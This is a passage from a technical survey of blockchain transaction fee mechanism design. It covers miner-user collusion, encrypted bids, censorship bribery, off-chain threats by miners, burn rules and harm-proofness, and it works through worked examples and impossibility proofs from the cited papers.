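Suppose a third user values the place at 5, and the users with values of 10 and 3 collude. If everyone is honest, each has a one-third chance of winning, and the colluders' expected joint utility is (8 + 1)/3 = 3. If the 3-bidder stays out, the 10-bidder wins half the time and their expected joint utility rises to 4.

Secrecy does not prevent this deal, because the deal is profitable whatever the third user bids. If his bid were below the price of 2, the colluders would gain even more, going from 4.5 to 8. Enforcement does not prevent it either, since the 3-bidder changes only her own decision to take part.

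Shi and colleagues prove that if block space is limited and miners can collude with two users, no useful mechanism satisfies UIC, MIC and SCP, even in the Bayesian sense.

1. Even with a committee, these tests force the miners' revenue to be zero. A coalition's joint utility is then just the sum of its users' utilities, so two users must never gain by one bribing the other. As in Goldberg and Hartline's proof for posted prices, it follows that one user's bid cannot affect another's expected utility.
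2. It also cannot matter whether the other user takes part at all. If Ann gained from the presence of someone who bids zero, she could add a bid of zero under a false name. If she lost from it, she could pay a user with a value of zero to stay out. Her expected utility is therefore the same however many users there are.
3. Now suppose 10,000 users compete for one place that nobody values at more than 10. At least one of them has no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance, so that user expects at most 0.001. By the second step, a lone user can expect no more than this either. The crowd can be as large as we like, so every user's expected utility must be zero.

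### Accepting a small gain

Shi and colleagues get around this result by allowing the coalition a small gain, ε. Their *diluted posted price auction* makes it almost useless for a colluder to stay out. If there are *k* places and no value exceeds *M*, the committee draws from a pool of at least

$$T=\max\!\left(2c\sqrt{\frac{kM}{\varepsilon}},\;k\right)$$

tickets. Each bid that reaches the price counts as one ticket, and the committee adds blanks if there are fewer than *T*. A place that goes to a blank stays empty.

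With 100 places, a maximum value of 10, two colluding users and a slack of 0.1, the pool has at least 400 tickets. If 100 users are willing to pay the price, each wins a quarter of the time and 75 places stay empty on average. A colluder who stays out doesn't change her partner's chance of winning, because a blank ticket replaces hers. If 402 users are willing to pay, her absence raises her partner's chance only from 100/402 to 100/401, which is worth less than 0.01. The miners can also receive 0.025 for each winner without pushing the coalition's possible gain above 0.1.

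With enough users, the block is full, and the value it delivers rises with the users' values. Without a committee, a fixed slack caps that value almost regardless of what users would pay. The drawback of dilution is that it wastes space when demand is low. If values rose a hundredfold and the slack stayed the same, the pool would have to be ten times as large.

The committee helps much less with miners' revenue. With a fixed slack, this revenue still grows only with the square root of the bids, as it does without a committee. Shi and colleagues' *proportional auction* achieves this rate when the block has room for everyone. Suppose a bid below 10 wins with a probability of one-tenth of the bid, and the winner pays half the bid. Users who bid 10 or more always win and pay 5. With ε = 0.05, the miners can receive 0.5 for each winner who bid at least 1, and a coalition with one user can gain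 at most 0.0625. If all values and prices rose a hundredfold, the miners' share could rise only tenfold, to 5 per winner.

### When some users are known to be honest

Wu and colleagues keep the committee but assume the designer knows that at least *h* honest users will take part and that their values are independent draws from a known distribution. Hiding the bids becomes essential under this assumption.

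The simplest case is *h* = 1, in a block with room for everyone. All users who bid at least the median value win and pay the median. The miners receive the median if the number of winners is odd and nothing if it is even. The honest user is equally likely to win or lose, so whatever the coalition does, the number of winners is equally likely to be odd or even, and the miners earn half the median on average. But if the coalition could see the honest bid, a member whose value was close to the median could change the number of winners from even to odd at almost no cost.

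For larger *h*, Wu and colleagues propose a *threshold mechanism*. Users again win by bidding at least the median, and pay the median. If there are at least *h*/4 winners, the miners receive a total of *h*/4 times the median, and the protocol burns the rest of the payments. Otherwise, the miners receive nothing. The table shows some outcomes with *h* = 100 and a median of 2.

| Honest bids of at least 2 | Fake bids of 2 | Total payments | Miners receive | Miners' gain after paying for fakes |
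|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0 | 94 | 50 | 50 |
| 47 | 10 | 114 | 50 | 30 |
| 24 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

A fake bid helps only if fewer than 25 honest bids reach the median. Wu and colleagues use a general inequality to show that this happens at most 0.19% of the time, which limits the average gain from any deviation to about 0.048 of a median payment. The true probability is far smaller, about 1 in 11 million with exactly 100 honest users. The bound holds for any number of colluding users and fake bids.

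The miners cannot add the fake bid only when they need it, because they do not know how many honest bids will reach the median. If they saw 24 such honest bids, they would add a fake one and gain 48, so the mechanism fails the ex post test.

### Limits on what the miners can earn

Every mechanism that pays the miners in this setting must rely on secrecy in this way. Wu and colleagues prove that miner revenue is again zero under an ex post guarantee, even if the designer knows that *h* honest users will appear. The guarantee must hold for every set of honest bids, including all zeros, so the earlier argument of lowering the bids to zero one at a time still applies.

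A Bayesian guarantee does not have to cover that case, because the honest bids are random draws from the known distribution. The argument still works for users beyond the first *h*. Lowering one of their bids to zero does not change the miners' average revenue, and removing that zero bid cannot reduce it, since otherwise the miners would add one themselves. The average revenue therefore cannot exceed what *h* honest users would pay, which is at most *h* times the mean value.

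If values are evenly spread between 0 and 4, the mean is 2 and the ceiling for *h* = 100 is 200. The threshold mechanism pays the miners 50, a quarter of the ceiling. The ceiling stays at 200 even if 1,000 users bid. About 500 of them would win and pay 1,000 in total, and the protocol would burn 950 of it.

A designer who knows only that most of the bids are honest can achieve far less. In their argument for this case, Wu and colleagues remove users until only two bids remain, which shows that the miners can expect at most twice the mean value.

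Wu and colleagues also remove the small slack from the threshold mechanism, at the price of limiting fake bids. They use linear programming to choose the miners' revenue for each possible number of winners. It must never exceed the total payments, and its average over the honest bids must stay the same however many of the coalition's own bids win. The odd-or-even rule does this for *h* = 1. For larger *h*, they prove that a solution exists if the coalition submits at most

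$$\frac18\sqrt{\frac{h}{2\log h}}$$

bids, counting both real and fake ones. This is a severe limit. With 100 honest users it allows none, and with 10,000 it allows two. Wu and colleagues argue that a coalition cannot post unlimited fake bids, since each needs an account with money in it, but this would hardly keep the number down to two. They leave open whether a strict guarantee needs any limit.

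When places are scarce, collusion between two users is still a problem. If more than *h* users bid, a strict Bayesian guarantee leaves every user with an expected utility of zero. For a guarantee that allows some slack, Wu and colleagues combine dilution with the threshold rule. With 100 places, two colluding users and a slack of 1% of the highest possible value, 1,600 honest users are enough to fill the block and give the miners essentially all the payments.

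### Auctions run by a platform

Online marketplaces face a similar problem, except that a separate seller owns the goods. A dishonest platform could tell the winner of a second-price auction that the second bid was 8, tell the seller that it was 5, and keep the difference. In *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, Chung, Wu and Shi (2025) consider coalitions between the platform and up to *c* buyers, and between the platform and the seller, but not coalitions without the platform.

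The results for platforms and buyers closely match those for miners and users. An auction can be truthful and withstand collusion between the platform and one buyer ex post, but the platform must then charge a fixed fee that does not depend on the sale. No useful auction withstands collusion between the platform and two buyers, even in the Bayesian sense. MPC does not remove these limits, because players can still add fake bids and collude over their real ones.

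For a coalition of the platform and the seller, timing matters more. Chung and colleagues use an ascending auction with a reserve price and a fixed fee, and assume that the coalition knows only the distribution of buyers' values and what it learns as the auction proceeds. Suppose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the price has reached 0.6 and one buyer remains. The coalition can sell for 0.6 or use a fake bidder to push the price to 0.7. The buyer would accept 0.7 only three-quarters of the time, so the fake bid earns 0.525 on average, less than the 0.6 from selling honestly.

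If the coalition knew that the buyer's value was 0.9, it would raise the price to almost 0.9. Chung and colleagues prove that if an auction must give an ex post guarantee against the platform and the seller, then for every possible set of values it can earn no more than some posted price. The same limit applies to a one-round auction even under the Bayesian test.

An ascending auction may need a round for every possible price. Chung and colleagues give a cryptographic version that takes a fixed number of rounds and keeps the same guarantees, provided nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption. It needs one untrusted platform instead of a committee. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of buyers, while they estimate that general-purpose MPC would need work proportional to the square of that number.

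### Several proposers at once

A blockchain can also weaken the miner's control by dividing each block among several proposers, who fill their parts simultaneously. *Price of Censorship* (Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sui and Aptos already use such designs and that they have been proposed for Ethereum and Solana. The proposers may be able to read the pending bids, but they do not see each other's choices, so two of them may include the same transaction and waste a place in the block.

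Milionis and Babel study this problem without coalitions. Each user knows only her own value and decides what to bid and how many proposers to send her transaction to. The equilibrium depends on whether a user pays once, no matter how many proposers include her transaction, or pays for every copy.

In one example, many users have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two proposers each have room for 40% of the transactions. If users pay for every copy, each sends her transaction to only one proposer. Everyone with a value above 0.2 gets in exactly once, which uses the space efficiently. If users pay only once, they send their transactions to both proposers. Even a user with a value close to 1 then fails to get in 6.4% of the time, and when she succeeds, the block contains 1.6 copies of her transaction on average.

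Saraf and colleagues study a different kind of deal, in which an outsider pays proposers to exclude someone else's transaction. The proposers see all the pending bids and know about the bribe, but they choose at the same time and do not collude. The outsider pays every proposer who leaves the transaction out, whether or not the others do too. Saraf and colleagues measure safety as the outsider's expected cost divided by what the user expects to pay for a place.

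Burning stops miners from profiting through fee deals, but it also makes this kind of attack cheap because miners lose little by excluding a transaction. At the fee levels Ethereum had in early 2026, the burned base fee was about 8.7 times the average tip. A bribe only has to replace the tip that the proposer would lose, so with a single proposer it costs about 9% of what the user pays. The tests for side contracts don't cover this risk because they count only fees and the value of places in the block, not what an outsider might gain from keeping a rival out.

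In simulations with 49 proposers, an outsider who bribes them to leave out a user's transaction has to spend about 2.5 times what the user pays. The simulated rule gives a proposer the tip only if nobody else includes the transaction. A proposer who refuses the bribe when all the others accept can collect the whole tip, so the outsider has to offer each proposer a large part of it.

However, Saraf and colleagues point out that a user could exploit this rule by colluding with one proposer to get her transaction included twice, which would spare her the tip. Their model does not include such coalitions, so the high cost of bribery does not show that the mechanism would pass 1-SCP.

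### Encrypted bids in practice

Auctioneers have used MPC outside blockchains, for example in a Danish sugar-beet auction cited by Chung and colleagues. Such systems depend on a few organisations not colluding, which is easier to arrange among known institutions than on an open blockchain.

For blockchains, Shi and colleagues say that their posted-price mechanisms can run on protocols more efficient than general-purpose MPC. Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that Ethereum developers were working on encrypted mempools, lists of pending transactions that nobody can read until later. They thought these might be used to implement the MPC-assisted model, but noted that nobody had proved that the proposed designs would provide everything the model assumes. To support the posted-price result, an encrypted mempool would have to enforce the random draw as well as hide the bids.

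Encryption had not ended selective exclusion on Ethereum by early 2026. Saraf and colleagues cite live monitoring data showing that about 35% of the builders that assemble blocks, and half of the relays that pass those blocks to proposers, censored some transactions. Builders and relays can filter transactions by their contents only if they can read them before the block is final. Saraf and colleagues also cite a protocol by Garimidi, Neu and Resnick that would make it harder for a briber to single out a target by combining several proposers with hidden transactions.

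## What if the colluders do not trust each other?

Hiding the bids stops a coalition from learning what outsiders would pay, but the tests still assume that its members know each other's values. The tests add up the members' gains and assume that a binding contract can divide any increase. Real colluders may lie to one another to get a larger share. If those lies would prevent every profitable deal, a mechanism that fails the tests might still be safe in practice.

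### Cartels with private information

Economists studied this problem long before blockchains existed. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, trace how the assumptions changed. Green and Laffont (1979) considered coalitions whose members all have the same information. Crémer (1996) allowed members to have private information, but only considered arrangements where honesty is a dominant strategy, and did not ask whether people would choose to take part. Laffont and Martimort (1997, 2000) treated the side deal as a mechanism that each member may refuse, and in which members tell the truth only if they benefit from it. They found that with two people and two possible types each, the designer can prevent collusion without losing anything if the types are independent, but not if they are correlated.

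Bidders can collude even when they have private information. In Che and Kim's example, a buyer needs a job done, and each of two suppliers privately knows his own cost, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. The suppliers can raise the price by first holding an auction of their own, in which each offers to pay the other for the right to bid unopposed. A supplier with cost $c$ offers $(1-c)/3$. With costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the cheaper supplier pays his rival 0.27, the rival bids 1, and the buyer pays 1. Both suppliers do better than under honest bidding.

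Che and Kim make the suppliers bear the consequences of any manipulation. The buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the *higher* bidder, who must then hire the lower bidder at the price he bid. The suppliers' joint profit is 2/3 minus the cost of whoever does the work. Honest competition already gives the work to the cheaper supplier, so collusion cannot raise that profit. Distrust matters when the designer wants an outcome that does not maximise the group's profit. The members would then like to change it, but the fixed total does not leave them enough money to make honesty with each other worthwhile.

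This solution does not carry over to fee auctions. It sometimes requires a losing supplier to pay, and a blockchain cannot collect from losing bidders in this way. With costs of 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the winning bid is 0.73, the buyer pays 2/3, and the loser has to add 0.07. Che and Kim also assume that the buyer is honest and that colluders meet only after each has agreed to take part, so they cannot plan to stay away.

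### Side deals that are truthful and voluntary

*Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) applies the same idea to deals with a miner. Suppose the protocol sets a price of 10, which the miner keeps, and a user values the place at 5. The miner can ask her to bid 10 and secretly refund 6. She gains 1 and the miner earns 4. But a user who values the place at 20 can claim to value it at 5 and take the same refund. She then gains 16 instead of 10, and the miner earns 4 instead of 10.

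The miner can also cheat. In an earlier example, two users valued the only place at 10 and 3, and the protocol burned a price of 2. The miner could promise the place to whichever user values it more, in return for a side payment equal to the other user's value minus the price. The 10-bidder should then pay the miner 1. But the miner can pretend that someone else offered 9 and demand 7, and the 10-bidder has no way to check.

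Ferreira and colleagues therefore count a side deal as a threat only if it meets two requirements:

- It is truthful. No user gains by lying to the miner about her value, and the miner gains nothing by hiding bids from the deal or inventing them.
- It is voluntary. The miner and each colluding user expect to do at least as well as without the deal, and no colluding user ever ends up with a loss.

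The colluders average their expected gains over all values, including the user's own. This allows more deals than letting each user decide after learning her value, so withstanding all of them is a harder test for a mechanism.

If the miner's refund gives everyone a net price of 5, users have no reason to lie, because even a user with a value of 20 gets the discount. But the miner now earns 5 instead of 10 from users who would have paid the full price. The deal is worthwhile only if it attracts enough additional users to make up for that loss.

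### Which prices survive

With one user and no randomness, every truthful auction is a posted price. A truthful side deal therefore replaces the official price with another. The user agrees only to a lower price, and the miner agrees only if the lower price earns more on average.

Suppose the user's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the protocol burns nothing. As shown earlier, the miner's expected revenue at a price of $p$ is then $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a price of 0.5. If the official price is 0.5, no discount can raise the miner's revenue, so no truthful and voluntary deal exists. If the official price is 0.8, the miner's expected revenue is only 0.16. A secret discount to 0.5 raises it to 0.25 and raises the user's expected gain from 0.02 to 0.125, so both want the deal.

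If the protocol burns $\beta$ per sale, the miner expects to earn $(p-\beta)(1-p)$ at price $p$, which is highest at $p=(1+\beta)/2$. Any official price from $\beta$ to $(1+\beta)/2$ passes the weaker test. With a burn of 0.2, that means any price from 0.2 to 0.6. Only a price equal to the burn would pass the ordinary 1-SCP test. Under the weaker test, the miner can therefore earn money, which UIC and 1-SCP together rule out.

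The safe prices form a single range like this for all "regular" distributions, a class that includes the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. Other distributions can leave gaps in the range. In one of the paper's examples, prices up to 0.38 and from 0.66 to 0.85 are safe, but the miner and the user would agree to lower any price in between to 0.38.

The requirement that deals be voluntary relaxes the test. Ferreira and colleagues show that if deals only have to be truthful, the fully burned posted price is again the only one that passes. For example, at a price of 0.5 without burning, the miner could give the place away. This deal is truthful and raises the miner and bidder's expected joint utility from 0.375 to 0.5, but the miner would lose its expected revenue of 0.25.

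The user could compensate the miner by paying a fixed 0.3 before she learns her value. Her expected profit would then be 0.2 instead of 0.125, and the miner would receive 0.3 instead of an expected 0.25. The paper's definition excludes this deal because a user whose value turned out to be 0.1 would lose money. A trader who sends transactions in every block might still accept it, so the protection is weaker against such traders.

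The theorem also covers only a single user, under a protocol that confirms nobody if more than one bid appears. It does not establish which auctions are safe when users compete.

### A miner who threatens users

A miner can also profit by making a threat instead of offering a discount. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) considers a miner who announces that it will exclude anyone who does not pay it a side fee.

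Suppose the protocol posts a price of 0.2 and burns the payments, the block has room for everyone, and users' values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest miner earns nothing. If the miner demands a side fee of 0.4, users face a total price of 0.6, which 40% of them are willing to pay. The miner then earns an average of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per user, and the average user's gain falls from 0.32 to 0.08.

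The burned posted price passes all five of the earlier tests when there is enough room, but it is still open to this threat. The threat does not violate MIC, which holds the users' bids fixed, because dropping bids earns the miner nothing unless users respond by paying. A mechanism fails the collusion tests only if joint utility rises, and here the joint utility of the miner and a user falls from 0.32 to 0.24, though the miner still gains because its share grows.

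Ganesh and colleagues call an auction off-chain influence-proof if the miner cannot gain in this way. In their model, the miner knows the distribution of values and first commits publicly to any side mechanism $M$ it likes. Each user may take part or ignore it and bid on the chain as usual. The users then play some equilibrium $s$, in which each does the best she can given what the miner and the others do. The auction passes if

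$$\mathbb{E}[\text{revenue from honest play}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\text{revenue from } M \text{ and } s]$$

for every such $M$ and $s$.

The test assumes that users believe the threat. When the protocol burns the whole price, carrying out the threat costs the miner nothing, so the threat is more credible. But the model covers only one block. A user who can wait for a different miner's block has less reason to pay, so a miner could probably collect less than the 0.16 from patient users.

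### A second-price auction with encrypted bids

Ganesh and colleagues propose a *cryptographic second-price auction*. Users submit encrypted bids, so the miner sees who has bid but not how much. The miner can add fake bids and, unlike in the MPC-assisted model, leave out real ones. It sets a reserve price before the bids are opened. The auction otherwise follows the rules of the earlier second-price auction with a reserve, extended to any number of places, and the miner keeps all the money.

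The auction passes the new test because of a result by Myerson. When values are independent draws from one regular distribution, no equilibrium of any other auction earns more on average than this auction with the right reserve. Whatever the miner announces off the chain, the users' responses produce an equilibrium of some auction, so the miner cannot earn more on average than it already does. The same result rules out gains from adding fake bids or leaving out real ones, since a miner who does this without being able to read the bids only creates another auction.

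For values between 0 and 1, the best reserve is 0.5, as in the earlier auction that passes Bayesian MIC. That auction failed when demand rose and the designer's reserve became too low. Here, a miner who learns that values now reach 2 sets the reserve at 1.

Letting the miner choose the reserve changes the meaning of MIC. Under the original test, a second-price auction without a reserve fails even if the bids are encrypted, because the miner would add a fake bid of 0.5 to serve as a reserve. Ganesh and colleagues consider this harmless, since bidding one's true value is the best strategy at any reserve.

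The auction still fails 1-SCP, even in the Bayesian sense. If the miner colludes with a user who values the place at $v$, the coalition gives up that value when it sells to an outsider, so it should act like a seller who has her own use for the good. If values are evenly spread, the colluding user should bid $(1+v)/2$. This is why the users with values of 0.3 and 0.6 in the earlier examples gained by bidding 0.65 and 0.8.

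These gains depend on the miner knowing the user's value. If the miner refunds part of the payment to users who say their value is 0.3, a user with a value of 0.9 will also claim 0.3. A contract that leaves the colluding user free to lie is again just another auction, and Ganesh and colleagues prove that no such contract can raise the miner's expected revenue, whether or not outsiders know about it.

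### Why one auction cannot withstand both threats

Ganesh and colleagues also prove that no useful mechanism can satisfy UIC, MIC, 1-SCP and off-chain influence-proofness together. This holds in the Bayesian setting, even if bids are encrypted and block space is unlimited.

1. As in Chung and Shi's argument, UIC and 1-SCP together mean that the miner's average revenue cannot depend on any one user's bid. It also cannot depend on how many users take part, because the miner could add a bid of zero, or a coalition could drop one. The miner's average revenue is therefore constant.
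2. Suppose some user expects to gain from taking part. The miner can demand half of her expected gain as an entry fee and exclude her if she refuses. With some probability, her value is high enough for her to pay. If she refuses, the miner loses nothing, since its revenue on the chain is constant. An influence-proof mechanism must therefore leave every user with an expected gain of zero.
3. If a user ever won with a value below the highest possible one, anyone with a higher value could imitate her and gain. So only users with the very highest possible value can ever win, and for an ordinary continuous distribution this has probability zero.

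A designer who insists on UIC and MIC must therefore choose between withstanding a trusted coalition, as the burned posted price does, and withstanding a threat, as the cryptographic second-price auction does.

### How much to burn

A follow-up by the same three authors, *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, works out which burns make an auction influence-proof. The answer uses what economists call a virtual value. If $F$ is the probability that a user's value is at most $v$, and $f$ is its density, the virtual value is

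$$\varphi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

or $2v-1$ for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It measures what a seller gains from one more sale after lowering the price for everyone. At a price of 0.6, for example, a cut of 0.01 adds a sale 1% of the time, for a gain of about 0.006. It also costs 0.01 on the 40% of users who would have bought anyway, a loss of 0.004. The net gain is 0.002, or 0.2 per extra sale, which equals $\varphi(0.6)$.

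A miner with full control over the price would lower it until the virtual value of the last user admitted equals the burn. A posted price $Q$ in an unlimited block is therefore influence-proof exactly when the protocol burns $\varphi(Q)$ per winner. At a price of 0.6 the burn must be 0.2, and at 0.5 it must be zero. The miner demands a side fee if the burn is too large for the price, and offers a secret discount if it is too small.

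The table compares the tests for a single user whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All five mechanisms pass UIC and MIC.

| Price | Burn | Passes 1-SCP | Safe from truthful, voluntary deals | Influence-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | No | No | No |

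The influence-proof price is the highest price that Ferreira and colleagues consider safe for a given burn. In their model, users must agree to any change, so they would block a price increase. But a miner who makes threats does not need the users' consent.

The *burn identity* extends this rule to every auction. It treats the miner as a customer who buys places for users. Including a user is worth her virtual value to the miner, and the burn is the price it pays. Let $\varphi_i$ be user $i$'s virtual value, $x_i$ her chance of winning, and $B$ the total burn. In an influence-proof auction with a regular distribution, there must be a convex function $U$ of the virtual values such that

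$$x_i=\frac{\partial U}{\partial\varphi_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B=\sum_i\varphi_i x_i-U .$$

Here $U$ is the miner's profit, with each winner counted at her virtual value. It must not change when the miner adds or drops bids with negative virtual values, and such bids must never win. With one user and no fixed block reward, the identity becomes

$$B=\varphi\,x(\varphi)-\int_0^{\varphi}x(t)\,dt,$$

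which is Myerson's payment formula with the burn in place of the payment and the virtual value in place of the value. For a price of 0.6, the user wins whenever $\varphi$ is at least 0.2, so the burn is $\varphi-(\varphi-0.2)=0.2$. In a second-price auction for one place with the best reserve, $U$ is the highest virtual value, or zero if all are negative. The formula then gives a burn of zero, as it should.

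The rule about who wins therefore fixes the burn. The paper shows that if users bid publicly and the mechanism uses no randomness, the only influence-proof mechanisms that pass UIC and MIC are posted prices with this burn, and they pass only when the block has unlimited space. The software must also know the distribution of values. If it does not, a designer needs both encrypted bids and a choice made by the miner, such as the reserve in the cryptographic second-price auction.

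Learning the distribution from earlier blocks could give miners a new way to manipulate the auction. Suppose the price is 0.6 and the burn is 0.2. The miner could bribe users whose values are between 0.4 and 0.6 to bid less than 0.4. They would lose anyway, so they should accept even a tiny bribe. It would then appear that 0.6 is the price that maximises revenue, and the software would stop burning.

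### Lotteries that pay the miner

Randomised mechanisms can achieve more than deterministic ones. The paper constructs a lottery for a single place that passes UIC and MIC and is influence-proof, even though all bids are public. The highest bidder wins with probability 1/2, the second-highest with probability 1/6, the third with probability 1/12, and so on. For example, if values lie between 0 and 1, the designer could admit only bids of at least 0.8 and burn 0.6 whenever someone wins.

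The burn deters the miner from adding fake bids. Suppose the only user has a value of almost 1. She wins half the time and pays 0.4 on average. If the miner adds a fake bid just below hers, her average payment under Myerson's formula rises to about 0.47. But the fake bid wins one time in six, which costs the miner 0.1 in burned money on average, so the miner loses about 0.03 overall. If her value were 10, a fake bid just below it would raise her payment by about 3, and the same burn would not deter the miner. A lottery of this kind therefore needs a known upper limit on values.

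The paper also reports randomised mechanisms that pass UIC, MIC and global SCP and still pay the miner. A similar lottery, with a minimum bid of 0.7 and 0.7 burned whenever someone wins, shows how this is possible. If two users value the place at 0.9 and 0.8, their joint utility with the miner is 0.2/2 + 0.1/6, or about 0.117. Swapping their bids would lower it to about 0.083. The miner earns about 0.033 from honest play.

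The new mechanisms require everyone to bid before the random draw, as in Gafni and Yaish's model. Chung and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes that colluders can act after seeing the draw, so it does not apply here. If they could, the 0.9-user would underbid and take the place whenever the draw favoured the lower bid, as in that proof.

Only the paper's mechanisms for limited blocks also need a known upper limit on values. With that limit, they settle the case that Gafni and Yaish had left open. As of December 2025, it was still an open question whether such a mechanism can exist for limited blocks without that limit.

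### Which threat matters more?

The case for 1-SCP is that some colluders do trust each other. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that might produce blocks and also pay the fees for its own transactions. Such a company knows its own values and does not need to bargain. Ferreira and colleagues likewise consider the older tests suitable for miners who trade in the market themselves. The designer also does not need to know how values are distributed to use these tests.

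The case for influence-proofness is that most users are strangers to the miner, who can still threaten all of them with one public announcement, without finding a partner or learning anyone's value. Such a threat can also do more harm than trusted collusion. If the miner keeps a posted price of 0.5 in an unlimited block, a secret discount for a user with a value of 0.3 adds a useful transaction and takes nothing from anyone else. By contrast, the side fee of 0.4 in the earlier example excludes every user with a value between 0.2 and 0.6. But when space is scarce, trusted collusion can also hurt outsiders by taking their places or raising their prices.

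Ganesh and colleagues favour the cryptographic second-price auction, partly because it also withstands colluders who do not trust each other, though they say it is unclear how best to implement it. In their follow-up paper, they ask whether useful approximate versions of the two properties exist, without choosing between them.

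## Is it enough that no coalition can profit?

A mechanism passes the tests so far if deviators cannot gain, even if they can hurt someone else without losing anything themselves. In the second-price auction with two places and bids of 10, 8 and 5, the 5-bidder can overbid and raise both winners' price to 7.99. He loses nothing by doing so, even without a bribe from the miner, and the auction passes UIC because he does not gain.

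### Why someone might do harm for nothing

*Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) studies people who care about others only when their own interests are not at stake. In one example, a broker has two clients in the same auction. The broker must get each client the best possible result, but if two bids are equally good for one client, the broker can choose the bid that helps the other. In a second-price auction of one item, the broker can then bid zero for the client with the lower value, and the other client wins for free.

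Some bidders want their rivals to do badly. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) reviews research on them, including work on bidders who care how much the winner pays. In auctions of several goods, spite can stop truthful bidding from being an equilibrium.

Paes Leme and colleagues call a mechanism nonbossy if no bidder can change what others receive or pay without changing her own outcome. For a single item, the only truthful, nonbossy mechanisms that never charge more than the bid are those that offer the item to the bidders in a fixed order, each at a fixed price. Group strategyproofness leads to the same rule, as described earlier. With several items, the seller can also set a price for each bidder and sell only if all of them accept.

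Blockchain developers call this kind of sabotage griefing. *Discouragement Attacks* defines an attack's griefing factor as the loss it causes others for each dollar the attacker gives up. If the attacker gives up nothing, the factor is infinite. In *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Zhang and colleagues propose a test that rules out an infinite factor in fee auctions, including when the attacker is the miner or a coalition.

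### Two versions of the test

Let $C$ be the deviators, $d$ any deviation open to them, and $i$ an honest player outside the group. A mechanism satisfies rational-harm proofness if, for all true values $v$,

$$U_C(d;\,v)\ge U_C(\text{honest};\,v)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_i(d;\,v)\ge u_i(\text{honest};\,v).$$

A deviation that does not hurt the deviators must not hurt anyone else. The weak version replaces the first $\ge$ with $>$, so it covers only profitable deviations. The 5-bidder's overbid leaves his utility at zero, so only the full version forbids it. A mechanism that passes an incentive test also passes the matching weak test, because it has no profitable deviations.

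As with the incentive tests, the deviators can be a single user, the miner, or the miner with some users. User harm-proofness protects the other users but not the miner, because any user can reduce the miner's revenue by staying out of the auction. Miner harm-proofness protects all users. Coalition harm-proofness protects everyone outside a coalition of the miner and up to a given number of users.

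### Why harm-proofness and incentive compatibility are independent

The second-price auction passes UIC but fails user harm-proofness. A first-price auction does the reverse. It passes user harm-proofness because, if honest users bid their full values, their utility is always zero, and no deviation can make it negative since nobody pays more than she bid.

Resistance to collusion also does not stop a coalition from harming others at no loss to itself. In the earlier auction, the two highest bidders win and each pay the lower of their two bids. The miner receives one payment and the protocol burns the other. Suppose the users value a place at 2 and 1. If everyone is honest, both pay 1, and the miner and the lower bidder have a joint utility of 1. If the miner drops the higher bid, the lower bidder wins alone and pays nothing, so their joint utility is still 1. The excluded user loses the utility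 of 1 they would have had, even though the auction satisfies 1-SCP.

The burned posted price passes all five of the earlier tests when the block has room for everyone, but it fails miner harm-proofness. At a price of 6, a user who values a place at 10 gains 4. The miner earns nothing from her transaction, so it can leave her out and deny her that gain without losing revenue.

### Four properties that cannot hold together

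Zhang and colleagues show that when a single miner fills a limited block, any mechanism that satisfies UIC, MIC, and harm-proofness against a coalition of the miner and one user never pays the miner. Such a mechanism also confirms nobody when there are more bids than places.

Here is their proof for mechanisms without randomness when a block has one place. Suppose a mechanism has the first three properties, and the higher bidder wins when the bids are 5 and 4.

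1. If she bids 6 instead, Myerson's lemma implies that she still wins at the same price, which is at most 5.
2. Now add a third bid of 5.5, and suppose it loses. The miner and the 4-bidder could have added it as a fake at no cost. It cannot lower the miner's revenue, because under MIC the miner must have no reason to drop it. Harm-proofness therefore requires that the 6-bidder still win and pay at most 5.
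3. But suppose the bid of 5.5 comes from a real user. The miner can drop the 6-bidder, have this user bid 6 instead, and add a fake bid of 5.5. The mechanism receives the same three amounts, so she wins and pays at most 5. She and the miner profit, and the real 6-bidder loses her place. Harm-proofness forbids this, so the bid of 5.5 must win after all.
4. The same is true of any third bid between 5 and 6, so by Myerson's lemma the 5.5-bidder pays at most 5. If the 6-bidder now lost, she and the miner could take over the 5.5-bidder's place in the same way. So both must win, but there is only one place.

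With more places, the proof keeps adding bids between 5 and the lowest new bid until there are too many winners. For lotteries, Zhang and colleagues first show that the number of users who can expect a gain cannot exceed the number of places. If it did, the miner could choose a draw that favours a partner over another of these users.

It follows that the miner's revenue is zero. If we add bids of zero to any set of bids until there are more bids than places, nobody wins, so nobody pays. Under MIC, the added bids cannot reduce the revenue, because the miner could drop them. The revenue must therefore have been zero without them too.

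The second step of the proof does not work for the weak version because it uses a deviation that costs nothing but is not profitable. With a longer argument, Zhang and colleagues show that the miner's revenue must still be zero. Chung and Shi had shown this for mechanisms that pass UIC and 1-SCP. The new theorem also requires MIC but lets the miner and one user profit as long as nobody else suffers. If the mechanism must also satisfy miner harm-proofness, it can never confirm a transaction, because a miner with no revenue could exclude the winner at no cost.

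Any three of the four properties are possible. Suppose a block has two places and, in the first three mechanisms, the price is 6.

- **No miner revenue:** the *singleton posted price* confirms a bid only if it is the only one and is at least 6, and the protocol burns the payment. If the miner colludes with a user, any outsider is at least the second bidder, so she would have won nothing under honest play and has nothing to lose.
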